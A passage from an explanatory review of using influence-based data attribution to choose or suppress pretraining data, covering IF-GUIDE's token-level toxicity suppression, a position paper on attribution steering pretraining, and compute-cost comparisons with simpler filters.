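The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets meant to teach safety, including plain refusals. This is twice the overall removal rate and looks like the confusion that DATE-LM measured. Keeping the refusals might therefore improve the filtered data further.

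### Suppressing tokens instead of deleting documents

Pretraining documents are long, and one document can contain both useful and harmful passages, so deleting it can remove useful text too. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions to find the documents that contributed most to toxic output. They then deleted those documents and retrained the model from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half cut it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%.

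Coalson and colleagues then changed both the score and what they did with it. They subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, because common words such as "the" had been scoring highly for both kinds. They also scored single tokens, which is possible because a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. They selected the highest-scoring tokens, mostly from documents where such tokens cluster, along with the tokens next to them, up to 2% of all tokens. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, the new training loss is

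$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\ln p_j + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\ln p_j$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. The second lowers the loss when the model gives the selected tokens less probability, so training pushes the model away from them. Coalson and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$.

This cut toxicity by up to a factor of ten while largely preserving fluency. Scoring the tokens took 7.5 hours with a 160-million-parameter model, compared with 145 hours for a billion-parameter model, and the selected tokens also worked for training the larger model. However, the same toxicity classifier was used to choose the target examples and evaluate the results, so the measured reduction may not cover harmful text the classifier misses.

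### Past contribution and future value

Researchers disagree about whether developers should use attribution to choose pretraining data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should, but not by simply giving the model more of whatever influenced it most. A text that taught the model basic grammar may have contributed a great deal but no longer be useful, while a difficult proof may become useful only once the model knows enough mathematics. The value of a change to the data therefore depends on the current checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains.

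They propose using attribution to discover a general property of useful data, turning the property into a cheap filter, and testing that filter on new data. Each step is a different claim and needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| These texts contributed | Attribution scores for a stated target | Whether more such text would help now |
| This property explains why | Inspecting the texts and ruling out other explanations | Whether the model really depends on the property |
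| The property predicts new cases | Predictions on data not used to find it | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data helps | A controlled training comparison that also checks for side effects | Whether the explanation was right, or the change works elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's computation in this way | A tested account of the model's internal workings | Which data to use next |

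Several results support attribution. GPT-2 reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer updates when trained without the Pile texts that had negative in-run values. Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity far more by using token scores than by deleting documents. Matlin and colleagues cite studies in which ratings of text quality disagreed with measured usefulness, so a classifier that scores only quality may miss something attribution would find.

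The evidence against this kind of scoring is mainly about how much compute it uses. Matlin and colleagues want every comparison to include the compute spent on scoring and on finding the property, and to give methods that need less compute the same total budget. In the DATE-LM pretraining test, comparing gradients took about 10 hours on eight graphics processors, and the training that followed took 1.5 hours. With the same budget, a model could have trained on randomly chosen documents for more than seven times as long. A longer run would not shrink this ratio, because each document used for training requires gradients for ten candidates. The GPT-2 study also saved less compute than it used to produce its scores.

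Developers can make up for the compute spent on scoring by reusing the scores, as Coalson and colleagues did across model sizes. But Matlin and colleagues note that the experiment reused the same token positions in the same billion tokens. It therefore doesn't show that the property Coalson and colleagues found carries over to new text, or that using it beats a low-compute token classifier once the scoring compute is included.

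Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but they say their position would be refuted if filters derived from attribution did not beat perplexity filters and classifiers on new data at equal total compute. DATE-LM does not test this, because it reports the compute each method uses but does not give extra training to the methods that use less. Even without that extra training, the educational-value classifier beat gradient comparison at both checkpoints.
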